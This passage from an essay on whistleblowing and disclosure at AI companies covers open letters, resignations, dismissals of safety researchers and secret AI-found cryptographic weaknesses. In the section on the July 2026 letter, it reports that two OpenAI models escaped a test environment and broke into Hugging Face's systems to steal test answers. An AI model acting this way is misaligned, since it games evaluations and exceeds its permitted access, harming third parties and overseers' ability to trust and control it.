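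He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but "broad confidentiality agreements" kept staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. The Hill reported that the signatories asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks and to support "a culture of open criticism".

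Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Of the seven who gave their names, six had left their companies, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was still in his job. A group letter with only 13 signatories and no company's support evidently didn't make most current employees feel safe enough to sign by name.

The letter revealed no technical secrets, so it avoided most of the danger of disclosure. AIWI credits the case with influencing California's SB 53, but says nobody knows how direct the link was.

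### Patterns in 22 cases

Kokotajlo's case is one of 22 in a study that AIWI last updated in March 2026. Six involve people who gave their names, and 16 involve anonymous sources. The table lists the six named cases and results that AIWI thinks each contributed to.

| Who | What they raised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
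| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models | An inquiry from Congress and changes to Google's AI ethics work |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from its products that the company had concealed | New online safety laws in the EU and UK |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety failings, including in the self-driving feature | A recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an AI image generator | Updated safety features |
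| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" signatories | Secrecy about AI risks | Some influence on SB 53 |

AIWI looked for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It then kept those about AI safety risks or the companies building the most advanced models. For the anonymous group, it chose 16 of the 30 cases it had tracked between March 2025 and February 2026. It invited the named whistleblowers to comment on the case studies but did not contact the companies.

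All these cases had become public, so AIWI's study would miss a problem that a manager fixed as soon as an employee mentioned it, or one that an employee gave up on after one attempt. Its finding that all six named cases affected the company therefore shows little about the chances of success, especially since AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect. The same selection may exaggerate how often internal channels fail. In four of the six cases, staff first raised their concerns inside the company, and the study includes those cases because the staff later went further.

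The personal consequences varied. Poulson resigned after about a month of seeking answers inside Google, and Google pushed Gebru out. Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 but is still unemployed. Jones still works at Microsoft. Three of the six have founded organisations that work on AI accountability, which suggests whistleblowers can have a career afterwards, though those who become well known probably have better prospects.

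AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 anonymous cases, 13 of which concern OpenAI or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many of the sources were among several people who spoke about the same case. Eight people told reporters that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, supported their account. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described requests for child sexual abuse material, some of which the company's chatbot had fulfilled. Some of the sources were federal employees or Pentagon officials rather than AI company staff.

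A single source could be enough when there was a document to check. One anonymous Meta employee was the source for a report on a 200-page policy that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. People did not have to trust the employee's judgment, whereas they would have to trust the judgment of someone who warned that future models may be uncontrollable.

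Anonymity is also less secure than it looks. In one of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news stories with this material and find out which employees had seen the leaked information. Leakers are somewhat safer when many people know the same information, because it is harder to identify the source among 200 people than among three.

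### More than a thousand signatures

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking. On 28 July, staff from several rival companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

The letter warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, so it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan,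 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of those he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

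Signing was therefore much safer than it had been for the 13 people who signed "Right to Warn" in 2024, since a company can hardly punish hundreds of employees for supporting a letter that it supports itself. Even so, many people withheld their names. When a GitHub user copied the list on launch day, it had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). That is 24% anonymous, compared with 46% for "Right to Warn". The larger number of signatories probably explains only part of the drop in anonymity, because the new letter also made a milder request and had the support of senior executives.

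The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. They also don't show what the other 90% or more thought, since someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, been nervous or never seen the letter.

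Some people signed to show each other that they agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge, in which people share a belief and know that the others share it. Common knowledge ends pluralistic ignorance. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people in rival companies and countries see that the others also want to slow down.

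AI company leaders had already expressed this fear in 2023. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement was also meant to create common knowledge. The 2026 letter added evidence that many ordinary employees were worried and wanted governments to prepare a specific response.

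Such broad agreement required cautious wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He objected that it opened with AI's benefits and never said plainly that AI could wipe people out. Mowshowitz also would have liked stronger wording, but replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people who agreed on the need to prepare could sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was.

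Other critics thought the letter went too far. Some saw any groundwork for an international agreement as a step towards tyranny, and others suspected the companies of seeking profit. Mowshowitz replied to the first group that preparing a way to slow down is different from deciding to use it. Several signatories also had doubts. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought that slowing AI down carelessly could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather people planned a slowdown carefully than improvised one in a crisis.

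### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was one of the July signatories. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first and largest stage of training models. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

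Coxon raised an alarm by describing what colleagues believed, but he published no documents or technical details. He told Axios, for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

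He left Anthropic after four months. Its staff have to stay for six months before they own any of their equity, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton and Samuel Marks, both safety researchers, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

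Hubinger had also signed the July letter, but it mentioned neither extinction nor the lack of a plan. Many people outside the company learned how worried he was only after Coxon spoke. Hubinger's reply doesn't show how common the view was at Anthropic, because colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to say so. They would have had to publicly contradict someone who had just given up his job over safety.

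The posts reached more than 100 million views within days, and dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Solender (2026) lists some of their proposals in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee.

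Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027. Coxon's warning had quickly changed what politicians talked about, but it had not changed the law. In New York City, council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on a package of AI bills on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

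### Why earlier warnings drew less attention

Others, some of them more senior, had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team there, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril.

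Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the responses to these alarms. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about a million in its first two days. If the strength of the message or the person's rank had determined how much attention an alarm received, Leike or Hinton should have drawn more than a researcher who had been at his company for four months.

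Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing. Early in 2026 American opinion turned against data centres, the huge computing facilities that AI needs, and by September 64% of people in one survey opposed building them quickly. Many people who worried about electricity bills were therefore ready to listen to criticism of AI companies. The July break-in at Hugging Face had also given them a concrete example of AI escaping control. Coxon's warning, unlike the earlier ones, also had immediate public support from colleagues.

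A less flattering explanation is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, even if the evidence hasn't changed. A post may pass a threshold of visibility for trivial reasons and then keep spreading because it is already popular. Lichtenberg points out that this can happen to true warnings as easily as to false ones, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

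Sharma gave much the same kind of warning seven months before Coxon and drew about a hundredth of the attention. This is discouraging for somebody deciding whether to resign in protest, because one person's warning may not be enough and the person giving it can't control the timing. But the earlier resignations may have made Coxon easier to believe, since by September 2026 the public had heard similar concerns from several well-informed people, although nobody has measured this effect.

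### "Alarmist" and self-serving

Some politicians thought the warnings were wrong. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Many serious researchers put the chance of extinction far below Hubinger's 10%, and some put it near zero. His figure is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, so it can't be checked against past cases.

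Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger of AI to make their products seem powerful. The suspicion was natural in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon insisted the fears were not a "marketing stunt". Coxon also told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

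This is a good answer for Anthropic, since he gave up money to say what he did. It is less complete for OpenAI, where he still has equity, but he had accused OpenAI too and wanted both companies to stop racing. Current staff can't give the same answer if they own shares in their employer. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising.

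Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, raised a different objection in a letter to Amodei on 5 October. He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. According to *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026), Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and wanted him to talk about how AI could defend the country. The letter quoted Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed.

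The warnings could still be true despite the real tension Moreno identified. A company can believe that its product is dangerous and still build it, if it expects that a less careful rival would otherwise build it. Coxon thought this reasoning could go too far. He told Axios that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes became "excessive paranoia", which helped people at Anthropic justify continuing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

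Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was their technical contact at the company.

The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do. They also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI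 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Their own accounts differ in detail. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job and that nobody told him what he had said wrong. Balesni, who was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, recalled hearing that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The letter added that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

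Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. She had also signed the July letter and coined the term "pacing", but OpenAI had endorsed the letter, so her signature is unlikely to have been the reason for her dismissal.

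OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. OpenAI didn't publish the breaches, and the three researchers have an interest in describing OpenAI's reasons as pretexts. Both sides could be partly right, since a company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Balesni invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing, which would at least give the three something definite to answer.

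The dismissals may discourage other staff whichever account is correct. Labenz lost his place on the red team in 2022 for talking to outsiders without permission, whereas Korbak was dealing with evaluators OpenAI had invited in. Employees who know only that Korbak somehow did this in the wrong way can't tell what they may safely say to METR, and the cautious ones will probably say less.

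## Telling the two problems apart inside an AI company

An employee who has seen a worrying test result often knows that colleagues have seen it too and said nothing. She should probably give a warning herself if they all want one and each is leaving it to someone else, but she should probably hold back if they have concluded that a warning would do harm. The decision rule described earlier covers both cases, but it needs numbers she rarely has. Six simpler questions can help her decide without them, though only partly.

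### Six questions

She can start by asking a colleague how he would feel if he heard tomorrow that somebody else had given the warning. If he would be relieved, as the households on the dark street would be to learn that a neighbour had rung the power company, he agrees that the warning is good and only wants someone else to take on the burden of giving it. That is the volunteer's dilemma. If he would be dismayed, as most of the HIV researchers would be to learn that one of them had described the virus at a conference, he thinks the warning is a mistake, and she should find out why before doing anything. This works better than asking him why he has kept quiet, since, like the students in the intercom experiment, he may not know.

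If she can't safely ask her colleagues, she has to consider whether they would have kept quiet even if they agreed with her, in which case she can infer little from their silence. If they argue openly about launch dates and faulty products but never mention this test, their silence means more than it would in an office where nobody disputes anything. Contracts can also keep staff quiet. Transformer reported that in 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking a concern to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Even if OpenAI was right, employees who believed otherwise would have kept quiet whatever they thought about safety.

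It also matters whether anyone can undo the act. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the curse is milder when people can reverse a mistake, though they may still waste effort on reversing it or get into a tug-of-war with whoever made it. But staying silent can also be irreversible, for instance if the company is about to release a model that anyone can download and keep. So she needs to compare the harm that publishing might do with the good that waiting might lose. Suppose she is 80% sure that publishing would do 1 unit of good, and thinks it would otherwise do 1 unit of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.6 units on average. If she could learn the truth by waiting a month, she would publish only in the good cases, which is worth 0.8 units minus whatever good is lost to the delay. Waiting is then better unless it destroys more than a quarter of the good. If the possible harm is ten times as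 large, publishing now is worth −1.2 units, and she shouldn't do it however much good the delay would destroy. Waiting gains her nothing if she won't learn anything in the meantime.

Both models assume that one person's act is enough, which isn't always true. The thousandth signature on the July 2026 open letter still added something, because readers cared how many people agreed. Someone deciding whether to sign such a letter can't safely leave it to others, but she can't impose her own judgment on everyone either, so neither model fits her well. Other acts need two people. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* imagines a political movement that any two advocates could start, and notes that two mistaken optimists could then do the damage that one could do if one were enough. A leak also needs two people if the journalist insists on a second source.

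The people able to act may also want different things than the people affected do. An AI company's staff often own shares in it, so a majority of them might oppose a disclosure because it would lower the share price. The unilateralist's curse gives no reason to defer to that objection, because it isn't a judgment about the common good. Outsiders can't vote on a secret they haven't seen, but an insider can ask a few of them whether they would want that kind of secret disclosed. Most would presumably want to know if a company had skipped a safety test it promised to run, but wouldn't want anyone to publish instructions for a weapon.

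Lastly, she can ask whether telling a narrower audience would achieve most of the benefit. Suppose telling a regulator would do 90% as much good as publishing if disclosure turns out to be good, and 10% as much harm if it turns out to be harmful. If the possible good and harm of publishing are equally large, she should prefer publishing only if she is more than 90% sure it would do good. If the harm would be ten times larger than the good, she would have to be about 99% sure. Someone who still wants to publish should be able to name something the public would do that the regulator can't or won't.

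### Stating an opinion or going to a regulator

The table applies the questions to four acts, from the easiest to correct to the hardest.

| Act | Who mainly bears the cost | What happens if it is a mistake | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly stating an opinion about danger | The speaker | Other people can argue with it | Volunteer's dilemma |
| Telling a regulator that the company broke a safety commitment | The person reporting | An investigator finds nothing wrong | Volunteer's dilemma |
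| Giving internal test results to a journalist | The source, and sometimes the public | Nobody can withdraw the results | Both |
| Publishing technical details of a dangerous capability | The public | Anyone may use the details | Unilateralist's curse |

An employee who says publicly that she thinks AI is dangerous may lose friends, promotion or her job. Her colleagues gain if the public takes the danger more seriously, and those who disagree can say so. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that freedom to act alone can do good when the harm falls on the person acting and everyone shares the benefits, which describes this case well. As in a volunteer's dilemma, each employee is tempted to leave it to somebody braver, but this isn't a pure example because a second voice usually adds weight to the first.

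A person doesn't need secret information to give a general warning. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that the encryption behind private messaging and web browsing depends on shaky mathematical assumptions, and that AI might break it. By then, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), AI companies had been discussing their own progress on this mathematics with the US government since the summer. Many of the companies' employees were presumably better informed than Pimpale.

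An employee couldn't simply have written the same article, though, because readers would have guessed that she had seen something. The more specific her advice, the more they could have inferred. They would have learned a good deal from "replace this kind of encryption by March" and nothing from "AI may be dangerous." She should treat an opinion as partly a disclosure if it lets readers work out a secret.

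Reporting a broken commitment to a regulator fits the volunteer's dilemma more closely. Suppose a company promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons and released one untested. Staff who know this will seldom think the public is better off not knowing, but whoever reports it takes a risk. One report is enough to start an investigation. Colleagues may disagree about whether the company broke its promise, especially if the wording was vague, but the regulator decides that, so an over-optimistic employee can't impose her reading on everyone. Employees also needn't worry much about repeating a colleague's confidential report, because a duplicate takes up little of the regulator's time.

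Telling a regulator about a missed test gives it nothing to misuse, but a report that contains a dangerous method is riskier because the government may have uses for the method.

### Giving test results to a journalist

Leaking to a journalist can have serious consequences for the source, even after she has left the company. Transformer reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. Colleagues who would welcome a leak therefore have a strong reason to hope that someone else is the source.

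If the information could also do harm, the curse applies twice, because any employee with the file can leak it and any journalist who gets it can publish it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of several media outlets holding a sensitive document, which becomes public as soon as one of them thinks the public interest outweighs the risk.

Journalists also catch mistakes, since a careful one will ask the company for its side and may leave out dangerous details. But she has to recognize those details to leave them out, and most journalists have never tested an AI model.

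The source can reduce the risk by separating what the tests found from how to reproduce it. The public can judge the managers from a statement like "The model helped with a forbidden task in 40 of 100 attempts, and managers released it anyway." The prompts that got past the safeguards add little to that judgment and could help someone misuse the model. Leaking the finding is then mostly a volunteer's dilemma, while the unilateralist's curse applies mostly to leaking the prompts. Often she can't separate them completely, because the company can deny a number given without evidence, and she may need the documents to prove it.

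### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. If someone finds a quick way to solve one, all the systems that rely on it are at risk until engineers switch them to a different problem, which can take years. In 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptographic systems, and the companies that made the models had to decide how much to publish.

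Anthropic published some results openly. In July it released an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*). Nobody protects data with the simplified version, so that attack put no one at immediate risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a different approach to a later discovery. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. This newer cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers,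 rests on different mathematics and doesn't share the weaknesses.

Suppose one of the researchers had wanted to publish the method. She could have been sincere, because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. But nobody could have taken the method back, and the people at risk could not have protected themselves quickly. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and also helps protect its secrets, called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades without naming the affected systems. People could follow that warning without knowing the method, and publishing it would have added a great deal of risk, so this is about as clear a case for restraint as an insider is likely to meet.

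The general warning was a separate matter, and delaying it had a downside. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they can store until they are able to read them. Some equipment bought today may also be impossible to secure later. An employee who wanted the government to warn the public in October would have had a good argument, even though publishing the method would have been a mistake.

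Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, defends careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that people need time to assess a dangerous discovery and repair what it affects. But she argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field's growth, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

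Her point also implies that secrecy can help only for a limited time. Suppose three other groups each have a 10% chance per month of finding the same weakness. The chance that at least one will find it within six months is then 85%. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, so on those assumptions the secret would last about as long as they need it. After that, keeping it would do little good and would stop other cryptographers from learning from it.

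Estimates of how soon others will find the main weakness depend partly on how the two companies found it. The companies wrote that they had found the weaknesses separately. But *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to the New York Times' sources, Anthropic had known of the main weakness since at least October and OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI knew what to look for, its success is weaker evidence that a laboratory with no hints would soon find the same weakness.

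Keeping the secret was difficult because so many people knew part of it. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who had seen the findings. One clue concerned a different Anthropic discovery, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods. The attack would need a quantum computer nobody has built. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers who had heard about it, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a text, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. This let Hoskinson keep the title hidden and still prove later that he had known it. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that a reader used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched.

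That leak did little damage because Anthropic published the paper the same day. But Hoskinson presumably thought his clue was safe, and a large group will usually include someone who makes that mistake. If 50 people know a secret and each has a 3% chance of posting a clue that gives it away, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. The newer secret had partly come out by 7 December, when the Times' sources identified the affected method as elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. Users can use this information to decide what to replace, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look, and it is too early to say which will matter more.

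### What a false alarm costs

People who favour restraint can object that even plainly stating an opinion may harm others. Before the joint statement, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, another widely used form of encryption. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency said its experts were reviewing the claim. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a US official felt the need to say that people "don't need to hoard food". VandeHei's sources say the companies had not cracked encryption, though they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

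Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had told readers of his blog that he was almost certain an important discovery existed, and that he had heard worse rumours he could neither confirm nor dismiss. Hundreds of people called him irresponsible, and one demanded that his university fire him. He replied that he had only refused to lie when asked. He was right about the discovery, which Anthropic then published. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, attributes much of the speculation to the lack of official details. On that view, the silence of people who knew the facts contributed as much to the panic as anything Aaronson wrote.

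False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose the public can't tell one insider from another, and thinks it equally likely that insiders' warnings are right 90% of the time or only 30%. It then gives the next warning a 60% chance of being right. One false alarm lowers that to 38%, even if the next warning comes from an insider who had no part in the mistake, while one warning that proves correct raises it to 75%. Predictions of disaster within a decade are hard to disprove early, but people may treat a few quiet years as a false alarm anyway.

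An alarm can speed up the thing it warns about, as the tester who reported Nathan Labenz to OpenAI apparently feared. For example, if rival governments hear that AI can find weaknesses in encryption, they learn that the search is worth funding. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that risk in December, presumably because people needed a reason to hurry to replace their encryption.

An employee can limit these downsides by saying exactly which danger she means, how sure she is and what she has not seen. If her warning is based on a specific capability that outsiders don't know about, her situation is closer to the unilateralist's curse, and she should check the warning with someone before speaking. If it is based on public facts and her own judgment, the main downside of speaking still falls on her.

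### Using the curse to keep people quiet

Critics of restraint worry instead that a company trying to avoid scrutiny can describe any leak as one person's reckless act, and cite the unilateralist's curse to make that sound respectable. Transformer reports AIWI's claim that an AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. Such a campaign involves no dangerous technical information, so a company that objected to it was probably protecting itself rather than the public.

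When a colleague invokes the curse to argue against a disclosure, an insider can ask what harm the disclosure would do, since being unilateral is not itself a harm. She can also ask which regulator or outside expert she may tell instead. If the answer is nobody, the colleague is defending silence rather than a better way of deciding. Finally, she can ask whether the company applies the same reasoning to itself. Any one of several rivals can release a dangerous model, and the most optimistic will tend to release first, so a company that asks its staff to defer to doubters should be willing to defer to them before a launch.

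Governments can misuse secrecy too. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or held back several unreleased AI models. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it isn't clear why officials keep it hidden. He also reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause their work on encryption, partly for fear that China might steal it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause. Outsiders can't tell who was protecting whom. They also have to trust the companies that the weaknesses are no immediate threat, because only a small circle has seen them.

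None of this justifies publishing the method, but it does suggest that some of the people who can check a secret finding should work outside the companies and the security agencies. One candidate is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members come from universities such as MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins. If such a group could examine the finding and say publicly whether the official description was fair, an employee who distrusted that description would have less reason to leak.

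### When the questions give no answer

A silent colleague is often both afraid and doubtful, so his silence alone doesn't show which problem is present. An employee considering a warning can ask whether he would support it if he were certain to keep his job. If he says yes, fear is holding him back. If he still says no, she needs to hear his reasons. When asking would reveal a secret, she can ask only people who already know it, or consult a lawyer or outside expert in general terms.

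She may not know whether a narrower recipient, such as a regulator, would act. Usually she can find out only by reporting the problem and setting a date by which she expects a response. If the regulator has done nothing by then, she has learned something she couldn't have learned from her colleagues' silence, and the case for telling a wider audience is stronger. She can't use this approach if the danger will arrive before the date.

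An engineer usually won't know whether rivals or hostile governments have already discovered what she wants to publish. If they haven't, publishing could give them a weapon, but if they have, secrecy mainly keeps defenders ignorant. An intelligence agency may know, which is a reason to tell the government first even if she doubts its motives.

She also has to consider whether she is the right person to act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that people tend to overrate their own ideas, and that the people most willing to take risks act alone more often. Those who misjudge an action are also more likely to carry it out badly. An insider can check how her earlier warnings turned out and ask someone who disagrees with her to look for flaws in the plan. If she has raised six alarms in two years and five came to nothing, she should want more evidence before raising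 a seventh.

Some disagreements will remain after all this. Two researchers who have read the same test results may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and at nearly zero, and no survey of their colleagues will show which is right. They can agree on what result in the next round of tests would change either of their minds. If the company plans to release the model before that round, the more worried researcher will have to decide whether to act without knowing the result.
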